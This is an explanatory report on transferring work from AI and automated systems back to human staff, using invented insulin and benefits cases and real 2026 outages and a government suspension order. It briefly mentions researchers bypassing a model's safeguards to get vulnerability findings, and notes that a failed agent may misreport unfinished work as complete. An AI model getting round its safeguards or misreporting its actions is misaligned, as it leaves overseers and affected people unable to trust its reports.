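# Handing Cases Back from AI Systems to Human Staff: A Safety Requirement in Health, Transport and Public Services

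## What is handback, and how does it differ from oversight and shutdown?

Handback is the transfer of work from an automated system to a person who can continue it. Suppose a man with diabetes is recovering from surgery in hospital and wears an insulin pump. A sensor under his skin measures his glucose, and software adjusts the dose to match. At three in the morning the software stops doing this. An alarm sounds, and a nurse comes to the bed. The patient still needs insulin, but the right amount has changed since the evening, and somebody now has to work it out by hand.

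The patient is imaginary, but automated insulin pumps are already in use. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* recommends that hospitals normally leave such pumps in automated mode after admission. In a small trial, *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients*, 18 ward patients used one for about five days each. The median time in automated mode was 95 per cent, with the rest spent outside it. For the larger pumps that deliver drugs into a vein, AI is still mostly a future possibility, and Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026) treat it as one in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*. Much of what researchers know about handback comes from cars, robots and older equipment, and it applies to newer AI systems only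 by analogy.

Handback is the transfer of a task or case from an automated system to a person who then has the responsibility and the means to deal with it. A case is one unit of the system's work, such as a patient, a vehicle on a trip, a call or a benefit claim. Receiving staff are the people who take over cases.

The nurse is responsible for the insulin dose as soon as she reaches the bed, and probably before. To take over the dosing, she needs the latest glucose reading, the amount of insulin the pump has delivered in the past few hours, a syringe or an ordinary infusion pump, a prescription that lets her use it, and enough training to choose what to do. The British guidelines *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* recommend that staff remove an insulin pump and start a conventional infusion or injections if the patient is acutely unwell or cannot manage the device, or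 if no specialist is available to advise. According to the same guidelines, a significant proportion of medical staff will be unfamiliar with the technology. If the nurse is responsible for a dose she cannot work out, the handback has not happened, even if the log records it as complete.

A handback also involves two parallel processes, in which one party gives up control and the other assumes it. After reviewing more than 300 papers on automated driving, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) proposed in *When terminology hinders research* that the first be called "handover" and the second "take-over". An alarm is only a request to take over, because the driver may ignore it, and the car must then carry out some minimal-risk manoeuvre by itself. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener (2017) call a handover "sufficient" when the driver is physically able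 to steer and brake, and "full" only when the driver also understands the situation around the car. Similarly, a handover to a nurse is sufficient once she has silenced the alarm and found the right keys, and full once she also knows where the patient's glucose has been heading and why.

The driving literature often uses "handback" in the opposite sense, to mean the driver's return of control to the car. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* uses it this way, as do Wintersberger and colleagues, who use "re-engagement" for the driver's return to a game or other side activity. In the University of York's guidance on AI in health care, *2.6 Handling change during operation*, re-engagement means the AI system's return to work after a clinician has had charge of the case. This sense is more useful when the subject includes patients and claims as well as drivers.

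### Oversight, shutdown and backup

Oversight means watching or approving while the system goes on doing the work. The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, gives a fair idea of what the word usually covers. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse it. All of these powers concern an output the system has produced. An overseer checks whether the dose on the screen is right, but the nurse at three in the morning has no dose to check and must decide what to give.

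Watching an AI system also prepares staff poorly to take over from it. The University of York guidance begins its argument with the risk that clinicians lose track of the patient's situation when automation takes them out of the loop. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 software agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) and warned that a user who is only watching may be complacent or distracted.

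Oversight and handback can overlap, since a good overseer steps in when things go wrong. Sometimes the overseer is also the person who receives the case. A driver who supervises one car, for example, is the only person available to take over driving it. The overlap shrinks as each overseer covers more cases. An official who samples the output of a system that handles a thousand claims a day may oversee it properly yet be unable to decide all those claims.

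Shutdown is a form of what Feng and colleagues call interruption, in which a user pauses or stops an agent. They distinguish this from takeover, in which the user assumes control of the task. The AI Act's clause on stopping concerns interruption. It requires that overseers be able to use "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Whatever duties other provisions add, this clause does not assign the system's work to anyone.

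When the nurse presses the stop button, software that may have been choosing the dose badly stops, and nobody takes over the choice. The insulin in such a pump is rapid-acting, so its effect fades within hours, and the patient can come to harm without any further fault in the machine. A stop button addresses the harm a system causes by acting, but not the harm that follows when its work ceases, which is greater the more the ward has come to depend on the system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that an emergency button gives little protection when the operator lacks information, training, physical access or time. It also notes that when the transfer of authority is unclear, each party may expect the other to act.

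A stop can also leave a task half done. Designers have to decide whether an agent should abort at once, finish its current step or undo recent ones, and Feng and colleagues list this decision among the conditions for a stop control to work. If a benefits agent halts after cancelling an old award but before opening the new one, the claimant has neither, even though both steps were correct.

Backup restores the system, through a copy of the data, a spare server or a restart. It may be quick enough to help the current patient. Until it succeeds, the patient needs insulin from another source, so backup shortens the period that a handback has to cover but does not replace the handback. The patient's situation may also have changed by the time the system is restored. If the nurse gave an injection while the software was down, the software may have no record of it and may give another dose. That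 danger is perhaps one reason why *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* recommends that pump users receive any supplemental insulin through the pump. Robot engineers treat the restart as a separate decision. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, quote a rule that a robot that has detected a failure resumes autonomous work only after a deliberate restart from outside the shared workspace.

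### Fallback and the safe state

A fallback is whatever does the work when the AI system does not, whether that is people, simpler software or another AI system. A pump that drops to a fixed, preset rate has a software fallback. If a nurse gives injections instead, the fallback is human, and only a human fallback involves a handback. Software and human fallbacks are often used in sequence, because a fixed rate can keep the patient stable for a while before a person has to decide what to do next.

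The trigger is the condition or event that starts a handback. It may be a soft limit, which warns that handback is near. The system may cross a soft limit but must never cross a hard one. The transfer state is what the system does from the start of the handback until a person has taken over. The University of York guidance lists the main options: carrying on, holding the output steady, or returning to the last output known to be safe. It also calls for a limit on how long any of them may last.

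A safe state is a condition in which the case can wait for a stated time without serious harm. For example, a stationary robot arm with nothing in its grip usually has a safe state, because it can stay stopped for days. A robot that is carrying a person has no safe state at the moment of the fault, so it has to do more before anyone can safely stop it. Depending on what still works, it may have to retreat under control, steady its load or set the person down, which are three of the responses in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*.

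Most cases in health, transport and public services lie somewhere between the idle arm and the carried person, and the words "for a stated time" matter most in these cases. The patient on a fixed rate of insulin is safe until his glucose drifts too far, and how soon that happens depends on what he has eaten and how ill he is. Some claimants have enough savings to wait three weeks for a decision, but others cannot get through the weekend.

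In the University of York guidance, "safe state" instead refers to how the AI system itself behaves after it has given up authority. The system may be off, or on "hot standby" to support a later transfer back. A system can be safe in that sense while the patient is in danger, so the term is better applied to the case.

If the transfer itself fails, Mavridou and colleagues require the robot to take measures to remain in a safe state and alert the operator. The designers must have specified beforehand who stabilises the situation, who diagnoses the fault and who decides what to do next. On the ward, a fixed rate might stabilise the patient, the nurse might diagnose the fault and a doctor might decide on the new treatment. A stop button does not assign these roles. Of the 361 requirements for human-robot teams that the researchers collected, 35 concern the visibility of the system's status and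 13 the division of responsibilities. Engineers may have given more thought to what a machine should display than to who should act on it, but the requirements come from only 14 sources, so these counts are suggestive at best.

### How handbacks differ from one another

A pump or a vehicle needs continuous control. Its state keeps changing during the transfer, so a description that was right a minute ago may be wrong now. Driving researchers measure the transfer in seconds, and Wintersberger and colleagues cite an estimate that ten seconds is suitable for most situations. They also point out that a car could release control gradually, or release steering and speed at different times.

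A benefit claim or a hospital referral is a case file, which stays unchanged if nobody works on it and can still be read the next day. Failures with files are harder to notice, because no alarm sounds when nobody opens one and a deadline passes. The reasons for a half-finished step may also exist only inside the system that has stopped. The research on software agents bears on this problem, but it did not examine public offices, so how far it applies is a matter of judgement.

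Many real cases contain both. The nurse takes over the insulin infusion and the record of past doses. For infusion pumps in general, Mamdani and colleagues report that only 9 to 15 per cent of US hospitals have connected the pumps to their electronic patient records, so in most US hospitals a pump's history does not reach the chart automatically.

The number of cases matters as much as their kind. The driving taxonomies assume one car and one driver, and the definition of handback fits that pair easily. A mass handback is the return of many cases at once from one common cause, such as a faulty update that stops every pump of the same make. Suppose that six nurses have thirty patients between them, that each takeover lasts ten minutes, and that the safe state lasts half an hour. Each nurse has five patients and can take over only three of them in time. Even if all six nurses are well trained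 and equipped, twelve patients are left with nobody able to treat them in time. A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the main system if the two share software, a network or a power supply.

Handbacks also differ in who starts them. Maggi and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that sorts every transfer of control in driving by who initiates it, who is in control afterwards, and whether it is optional or mandatory. In a car, the initiator is either the system or the driver. Wintersberger and colleagues further divide system-initiated transfers into scheduled ones, such as at the end of a motorway stretch, and imminent ones. Hospitals and public offices need a longer list of possible initiators, because the person affected may not be the operator and because much can go wrong outside both the operator and the system.

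The information available to the receiving staff depends largely on who or what starts the handback. A system that starts it can issue a warning and a summary, unless a fault has disabled those functions. A member of staff who starts it has already noticed that something is wrong, but may interrupt the system partway through an action. A patient who no longer wants to manage his pump, or a claimant who asks for a human decision, does not set off an alarm, so the handback depends on the request reaching someone with the authority to grant it. An outside event, such as a power cut, a cyberattack or a supplier's withdrawal of the product, may come without warning, leave no usable record and return many cases at once.

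## Why might AI systems have to return their cases at short notice?

The least disruptive reason is that the system cannot handle a particular case. A claimant's income may fit none of the categories in a benefits system, or a patient on steroids may need more insulin than the pump's software will give. Usually one case returns to one organisation while the rest of the work continues. Staff may have plenty of warning if the system detects early that it is nearing a limit. Otherwise, the first sign of trouble is a wrong dose or decision. Occasionally, many cases return together. A change in benefit rules, for instance, may leave the system unable to handle thousands of claims on the same morning, at every office that uses it.

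### Technical outages

Software in a hospital or an office can use an AI model that runs on the developer's servers. It sends each request to them over the internet, through an interface called an API. When the servers fail, all the developer's customers can stop getting answers at the same time.

Such failures are common and mostly short. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reported 99.46 per cent uptime for its API over the 90 days to late August, which amounts to nearly twelve hours of lost service. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?*, a monitoring service counted more than 100 incidents affecting OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, between mid-August and mid-November 2026, including faults in minor features as well as wider disruptions.

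Customers usually get no warning before an outage starts. According to the timeline in IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026), ChatGPT had raised error rates for 4 hours and 24 minutes that day. OpenAI's first notice already described the problem as identified, so some requests had presumably been failing before OpenAI told anyone outside the company.

The developer's own maintenance is one source of these faults. On 14 July 2026, a change to OpenAI's traffic routing sent too many web users to too few servers, and some users could not load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). In another incident OpenAI describes, an incompatible update disrupted the service that checks users' identities. The first period of errors ended at 2:50 a.m. and a second began at about 4:24 a.m. An organisation that gave its cases back to the system at the first recovery would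 have had to take them over again about an hour and a half later.

An AI system can also keep running but lose access to the information it needs. In November 2026, a Microsoft 365 failure cut AI assistants off from the documents and correspondence their users kept there, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал (*Слідом за Microsoft збої почалися у Claude*, 2026). Claude had an outage at about the same time, and the outlet could not say whether the two were connected. It may not matter much to a caseworker whether the assistant is down or has lost access to documents, because it cannot decide a claim without the claimant's file.

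### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, three well-known chatbots failed within hours of one another. Errors began on several Claude models at about 13:23 UTC and on Grok, the chatbot of SpaceXAI (also called xAI), at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Anthropic posted its first notice at 13:26 and dated the end of the trouble to 16:16, according to a copy of its updates in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Errors on ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, followed, and OpenAI's record of them runs from 14:58 to 16:55, according to a copy in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Grok was out longest, for 3 hours and 37 minutes.

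That last figure comes from Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, who compared the three companies' timelines and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. Ticong starts the OpenAI incident at 14:43, but Pulsetic's copy gives a later start time, which reduces the overlap to 78 minutes. Users of Google's chatbot, Gemini, also reported failures that day, though Google had not confirmed a widespread outage when Ticong wrote.

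Anthropic and OpenAI both described their incidents as "elevated errors", meaning that more requests than usual failed while others still went through. This makes handback difficult because staff have no clear moment to take over and may not know which cases the system has finished. The supplier's severity label is little help either, since Pulsetic's copy lists the OpenAI incident as minor. Service also does not always return for everyone when an outage ends. OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their phones with it again.

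The three outages may have coincided by chance, since the companies gave separate explanations and the obvious shared suppliers seem to have been working. Ticong reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed infrastructure problems, while SpaceXAI had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. ITPro found in *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and that the network company Cloudflare denied any significant disruption.

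SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which it did not name, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Other organisations evidently ran work in the same centre, so services with different owners can depend on one building. An outage could also spread between services that share no equipment, if people who lose one chatbot switch to another in large numbers. None of the three companies has reported that this happened on 3 September.

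### Attacks, defects and pauses

After a security compromise, unlike in an outage, the organisation has to stop the system deliberately, because an attacker may have altered what it does. Staff may be able to choose the exact moment, but they cannot safely wait long. The attacker may also have changed the system's records, so the summary that receiving staff would normally rely on may be unreliable. If the break-in is at the supplier rather than at a single hospital, all of the supplier's customers may have to take back their cases, including those whose own security was good.

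A discovered defect is different because the system works as well as it did the day before. Suppose that a dosing program turns out to give too much insulin to patients with kidney disease. The hospital can take back those patients at once and leave the rest with the program while staff prepare. If nobody knows which patients the defect affects, the hospital has to take them all back with little time to prepare. Every hospital with the same version has the same defect, however carefully it runs the program. Staff may also have to reopen old decisions as well as take over new claims, for example if a benefits system has been misreading one kind of payslip since spring.

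A developer's pause returns cases to staff only if it extends to a model already in use, and then it affects all of that model's customers. If the developer only pauses the training of its next model or holds back a release, the models already in service can go on working. In June 2026, for example, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Customers outside that group had to wait for the model, but it was not yet handling any of their cases. When a developer pauses a model in use, it sets the date and can give months of notice, but it will probably give much less if it is stopping the model because of a danger it has just found.

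### The government order of June 2026

A government order can come without notice, even to the developer. On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive computer security work. At 5:21 p.m. US Eastern time that Friday, the company received a US government directive about both.

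The directive was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying technology to foreigners. It required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not detail the security concern. The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models and argued that weaker ones could find the same flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

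Although the order concerned only foreign nationals, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Even an American hospital with only American staff would have lost access. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

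In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, one user, Willison (2026), describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last answered normally just before 9:58 that evening, and at 9:59 the script received an error message, a little over four and a half hours after the directive reached Anthropic. Willison had quoted the company's public statement at 9:01, so a customer who saw the statement as soon as it appeared had at least about an hour's notice, on a Friday night. Other customers may have lost access at slightly different times.

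The suspension lasted nineteen days for most users. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, on 30 June it lifted the controls, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms. Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised them only that it would restore access as quickly as possible. On 12 June nobody could tell customers how long the suspension would last, so they had to arrange extra staff without knowing whether they needed them for one night or three weeks, which require different arrangements.

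The model was also slightly different when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It does so in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had good reason to test it again in July.

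Those three days limit what the episode can show about harm. A hospital is unlikely to have moved patients' care to a new model between a Tuesday and a Friday, although Greenberg Traurig notes that some software adopts a supplier's latest model automatically, so an organisation could have come to rely on it that soon. The episode is still strong evidence of how little notice organisations may get, because the developer withdrew a widely available model from everyone within an evening, for a reason unrelated to how well the model was doing its customers' work.

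### Shared suppliers across sectors

Suppose a hospital's appointment desk, a bus company's enquiry line and a city's benefits office all use software built on the same model and installed by the same contractor. Each sensibly plans to ring the contractor and bring in temporary staff if the software fails. When the model fails, all three ring the same contractor and perhaps the same staffing agency, so plans that would each be adequate alone can fail together. Planning within a single sector would not reveal this problem. A health regulator can make hospitals plan for losing the software, but it has no authority over the bus company and may not know that the two share a supplier.

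The argument depends on how far such organisations rely on the same few models. Some suppliers clearly intend them to. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will build products on Claude for clients in health care and the public sector, among others, and that DXC Technology will integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. These announcements describe what the companies plan to sell, so they are not evidence that a hospital or an airline would have to take back any cases if Claude failed.

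The accounts of June and September add little on this point. Greenberg Traurig writes mainly about sales platforms, coding environments and similar business software, and Ticong about coding and workplace tools. Neither names a hospital, transport operator or public agency that had to take over work. The closest example is a notice on Duke University's *AI* (2026) status page, which warned on 3 September of disruption to ChatGPT, Codex and other applications that rely on OpenAI's models, and then of trouble with Claude as well. It shows that one large institution was exposed to two suppliers at once, but not that anyone was harmed. The case for planning across sectors therefore rests on how suppliers and customers are connected. These events do not show how many patients, passengers or claimants a failure would reach.

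The argument also does not apply to some systems. An insulin pump that runs its own dosing software keeps working when a chatbot stops. A separate service for one sector may also help. Anthropic's status page listed 100 per cent uptime for Claude for Government over the same 90 days in which its general API had less. But separate servers would not have protected a customer from the June order, which applied to the models wherever they ran.

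### Switching to a second model

When one supplier has a short outage, switching to a second model that can do the work is probably a better first response than calling in staff. Software can redirect its requests in seconds, while a caseworker may take hours to arrive and a nurse may have to leave other patients. In the June suspension, for example, the error message that Willison received included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8. A customer whose software could do so safely did not need to hand cases back to staff.

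A reserve model helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. A customer who had taken the advice in June and kept Opus 4.8 as the reserve for Fable 5 would have been poorly protected on 3 September, when Anthropic listed both models as affected. At 15:25 the company reported that Fable 5 had recovered and Opus 4.8 had not. A reserve from another company would have been safer, but OpenAI and SpaceXAI also had problems for over an hour that day. Even models that share no equipment may rely on the same data, such as patient records, and neither is much use when those records are unavailable.

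Switching also takes preparation. Ticong points out that software tied to one supplier's API cannot switch automatically unless somebody has set this up beforehand. Ticong suggests removing the main model from a task for a while to see whether employees can finish it with the other one, without requesting new access, rewriting their instructions to the model or waiting for an engineer. This test may show that the second model lacks a permission or does not receive the case history. Without that history, a model that takes over halfway through a claim may ask the claimant for the same information again, or repeat a step that the first model had completed.

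Even when another model could technically take over the work, the organisation may not be free to use it. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their validation procedures, promises to customers, data-handling rules and any regulations for their sector before they switch models. Few hospitals could complete these checks in the hour or so that some customers had on 12 June. A hospital that has not done them in advance must choose between using an unapproved model and returning the cases to its own staff.

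An order could also cover both models. The June directive covered two versions of one model, and in the same month the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so the government was concerned about more than one developer. But it did not withdraw two companies' working models together, and older models stayed in service. An older model from a different supplier is therefore a sensible backup against this kind of order, if it can do the work. An order that targeted a use of AI, such as setting drug doses, would be harder to plan for because it could rule out every model at once.

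A second model may not help, either, when the first has to return a case because of something in the case itself. If the first model fails because a claimant's circumstances are unusual, another model trained on similar material may make the same mistake with equal confidence. And if the claimant has asked for a person to decide, switching models does not meet that request.

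## What are the steps of a safe handback?

In a safe handback, the system detects a trigger, enters the transfer state, alerts a named person and passes on the case. Once that person accepts it, the system gives up control and switches off or goes on standby. It keeps a record throughout, and staff may later return the work to it. The order matters most around acceptance, because nobody is looking after the case if the system gives up control too early, and two parties may act on the same patient if it keeps control afterwards.

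Most of these steps come from the University of York's guidance on AI in health care. The guidance is part of a project on intravenous drugs in intensive care, described in the university's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*. It lists what a hospital should define, and the hospital sets the numbers. The named recipient and the confirmed acceptance come from work on robots and operations management. ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international specification on the controllability of AI systems, also covers the transfer of control.

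Suppose the man with diabetes has become more ill and is now in intensive care, where software controls his insulin drip. The software reads a glucose sensor and can change the drip rate every ten minutes. The system and all the times, readings and limits that follow are invented, and none of them is a clinical recommendation.

### Detecting the trigger

The hospital has to decide how much the software may do without approval. The University of York guidance leaves open whether a system should have the same authority as a clinician or less. In the example, the software has less. It may give up to 6 units of insulin an hour, its hard limit, and only a doctor may order more. Its soft limit is 4 units an hour.

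The insulin rate passes 4 units an hour at 02:20, and the software sends the bedside nurse a message that a handback may be near. She doesn't need to take over yet, but she can look for a cause of the rising rate, such as a new infection, and put off any long task elsewhere. At 03:00 the patient's glucose is 15 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), well above his target range of 6 to 10, and the software calculates that he needs 7 units an hour. It isn't allowed to give that much, so the handback starts.

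A hard limit can apply only to something the system controls. Software can keep an infusion below 6 units an hour, but it can't guarantee that a patient's glucose will stay below 15 mmol/L. The hospital can still use a glucose reading to trigger a handback, as long as nobody assumes the trigger will keep glucose below that level.

Crashed software cannot report its own failure, so the guidance tells hospitals to consider whether the system should monitor itself, whether another part of the care system should monitor it, or both. In the example, the pump starts a handback if it receives no signal from the software for fifteen minutes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that every monitored condition have a threshold, a response, a deadline for that response and someone with the authority to resolve it. The survey also notes that gradual changes, such as an increase in human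 corrections, can reveal a shrinking safety margin before any single event counts as a failure.

Software agents show different signs of trouble. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a second, smaller program that monitors the agent and hands the task to a person if the agent keeps repeating a step, takes unusually long or meets a task that needs careful judgement. A prototype completed 84 per cent of 517 runs with this monitor and 76 per cent of 512 runs without it. The handoffs explain almost none of the gain, because there were only three and one succeeded. The average run took about a tenth of a millisecond, far too short for a call to a large language model, so the tasks were presumably simulated. The triggers are sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence that they would catch real failures in time.

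### What the system does while it waits

The reason for the handback determines whether the software should keep adjusting the dose, hold the present rate or return to the last safe rate.

Continuing to adjust the rate makes sense if the software's data and calculations are still sound and the patient would get worse otherwise. Holding the rate is reasonable if his condition changes slowly compared with the time staff need to arrive. If the recent doses are suspect, the software should return to an earlier rate. For example, if the sensor had been reading too high for the past hour, the present rate would be too high, and holding it could push the patient's glucose dangerously low. Returning to the evening's 2 units an hour would remove most of the excess. But if he really has developed an infection, the rate that suited him in the evening is now too low.

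When nobody knows the cause, the hospital has to consider which mistake would do harm sooner. Far too much insulin can make a patient lose consciousness, while 15 minutes with too little usually does much less damage. A lower rate is therefore the safer guess for insulin, but it might be the wrong guess for a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure.

In the example, the cause is clear because the software has reached the limit of its authority. It sends no further changes, so the rate should stay at 5.5 units an hour. The software could have kept adjusting the rate up to 6, but the gain would have been small, and a fixed rate keeps the case summary accurate while somebody reads it.

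The hospital allows this state to last fifteen minutes. If nobody has accepted the case by 03:15, the pump drops to 2 units an hour and an alarm sounds across the whole unit. This limit should depend on how long the patient can safely stay on a fixed rate. If staff regularly need longer than that to respond, the hospital needs more staff nearby or a longer-lasting fallback, because extending the limit would only hide the problem.

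The same choice arises with a benefit claim, where it is easier to overlook. If a system finds a discrepancy in a claimant's income, it can keep recalculating her payments, leave the current payment in place or restore last month's amount. Suspending the payment is a large change for a claimant with no savings and may harm her well before a caseworker opens the file, though many offices might consider it the cautious option.

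### Alerting a named person

If an alert goes to everyone on a unit, each person may assume that somebody else will answer it. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue that an organisation should give a system more autonomy only when each safety property has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a clearly assigned "escalation owner". Their argument is conceptual and draws on operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex organisations. They did not test the idea in hospitals.

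In the example, the alert at 03:00 goes to the bedside nurse by name. She is helping to turn another patient and does not answer. At 03:03 the alert moves to the nurse in charge, and if she did not answer either, it would move to another named person three minutes later. The names have to come from the current rota, or the alert may go to someone whose shift has ended.

The handback alert also has to stand out from routine alarms. *Intravenous smart pump usability in acute and critical care* (2025) reports that alarm fatigue and staff workarounds are common with infusion pumps. A nurse who hears dozens of pump alarms in a shift may well silence one more without reading it. The alert should state what the nurse has to do and by when.

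The person who answers may still be unable to do everything the case requires. The nurse in charge can check the patient and the pump, but in this hospital she cannot order 7 units of insulin an hour. At 03:00 the system therefore alerts the on-call doctor as well, so that the prescription is not delayed until the nurse realises she needs a doctor to write it.

### Passing on the case

The recipient needs to know the patient's present condition, what the system has done, what it has left half done, what is uncertain, how much time remains and what the next safe step is. In the example, the nurse in charge opens this summary at 03:04:

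| Item | What the nurse reads (invented) |
|---|---|
| Present condition | Glucose 15 mmol/L at 03:00, up from 11 at 02:00 |
| Actions done | Insulin raised in steps from 2 units an hour at 01:00 to 5 at 02:40 |
| Actions half done | Change from 5 to 5.5 units an hour sent at 02:50, not confirmed by the pump; potassium test ordered at 02:45, no result |
| What is uncertain | Cause of the rise; sensor last checked against a blood sample at 22:00 |
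| Time left | Pump holds its rate until 03:15, then drops to 2 units an hour |
| Next safe step | Read the rate on the pump, then test a blood sample before changing the dose |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly recommends that a handover communicate the current state, the hazard, the task in progress, the system's limitations, the available actions and the remaining time. The handover also needs to list half-finished actions separately, because a description of the task can easily leave them out.

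The University of York guidance suggests supporting the handover with an audit log of the clinical readings, surrounding conditions and system settings that influenced the software. It also stresses that the clinician must be able to understand the situation quickly. A full log is too long for that, so the six items should fit on one screen, with the log available to anyone who needs it.

The next safe step in the table is for the nurse to check the pump and a blood sample, because the summary may be wrong. If the sensor is faulty, the first line is false, and a nurse who acted on it before checking would repeat the software's mistake.

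### Evidence from handovers between doctors

Hospitals have long managed a similar transfer, the handover between doctors at the end of a shift. Many now use a method called I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Doctors in training on children's wards attended a workshop, practised through role play and received feedback from senior staff. The researchers reviewed 10,740 admissions, comparing the six months before the programme with the six months after its introduction.

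Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries from medical care fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. The rate of non-preventable injuries hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals were treating healthier children or recording less harm. A spoken handover took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after.

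The study had no comparison group of hospitals, so other changes over the same period may have contributed to the fall in errors. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved across the study. Medication errors, which matter most for an infusion, did not fall significantly. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that handovers were still better after 18 months but found no significant change in readmissions or urinary infections. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* adds that further study is needed on whether more experienced doctors keep using the method.

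These studies apply only partly to AI systems, because they examined doctors handing cases to other doctors at the end of a scheduled shift, when the receiver could ask questions. Software that has just failed may hand back a case without warning, and the nurse who receives it may have nobody to ask. The studies give some support to using a standard list of contents and repeating the main points, since both help the person who receives the case. They cannot show that a summary written by software would be accurate, and they do not measure how fast someone who was not following the case regains an understanding of it. Research on driving has examined that recovery time more directly.

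### Half-finished actions

Suppose a benefits agent instructs a bank to pay a claimant £400, and the connection fails before the bank replies. The bank may never have received the instruction, or it may have made the payment and its reply was lost. The agent cannot tell which happened, because in both cases it gets no answer. The caseworker who takes over finds no payment recorded in the file. If she pays again, the claimant may receive £800 and later have to repay half of it, but if she does not, the claimant may have nothing to live on.

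The opposite mistake can happen with a dose of medicine. If the file shows only that the software ordered the dose, the next nurse may assume the patient has had it when nobody has given it. Both mistakes come from a record that is accurate but incomplete.

Such gaps are especially hard to close for software agents, because their unfinished work is harder to see than a tray that a robot has half lifted. A single task may leave traces in bank records, an email account and a case file, and no one screen shows them all. An agent may also have several steps in progress at once. Because it chooses its steps as it goes, staff cannot look up what it was about to do in a written procedure.

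Xu proposes that the monitoring program pass on the user's original request, the conversation, any partial results, the state of the task when the agent failed, and an explanation of what it was trying to do. Staff need all of this, but an agent that has failed may misreport its work. For example, it might list a payment as complete because its plan had reached that step. The summary should therefore point the caseworker to the bank's records, which are better evidence.

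Designers can prevent some of these problems by having the agent record each action before starting it and add a second entry when confirmation arrives. The caseworker can then check any action that has no confirmation. The agent can also give each payment a unique reference, so that a bank whose system supports this will refuse a second payment with the same reference. These measures help less with letters and telephone calls, which nobody can take back.

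In the infusion example, the nurse can settle one of the two open items in seconds by checking the pump's display, which shows whether the rate is 5 or 5.5 units an hour. The other item, the potassium result, takes longer because somebody has to ring the laboratory to ask whether the sample arrived. The doctor will want that result before raising the insulin dose much further, because insulin lowers blood potassium.

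### Privacy and the case summary

A detailed summary can reveal things the person concerned never meant to share with a stranger. Meta ran into this problem in September 2026 with Muse, its AI agent, which can telephone US businesses for a user. *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes a test in which Muse could pass calls to human contractors. Meta switched the feature on for half of its employees, who could opt out. One reason for using human callers was that some businesses would not deal with an AI caller, and one employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up. A Meta vice-president said some tests indicated that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95 and 98 per cent.

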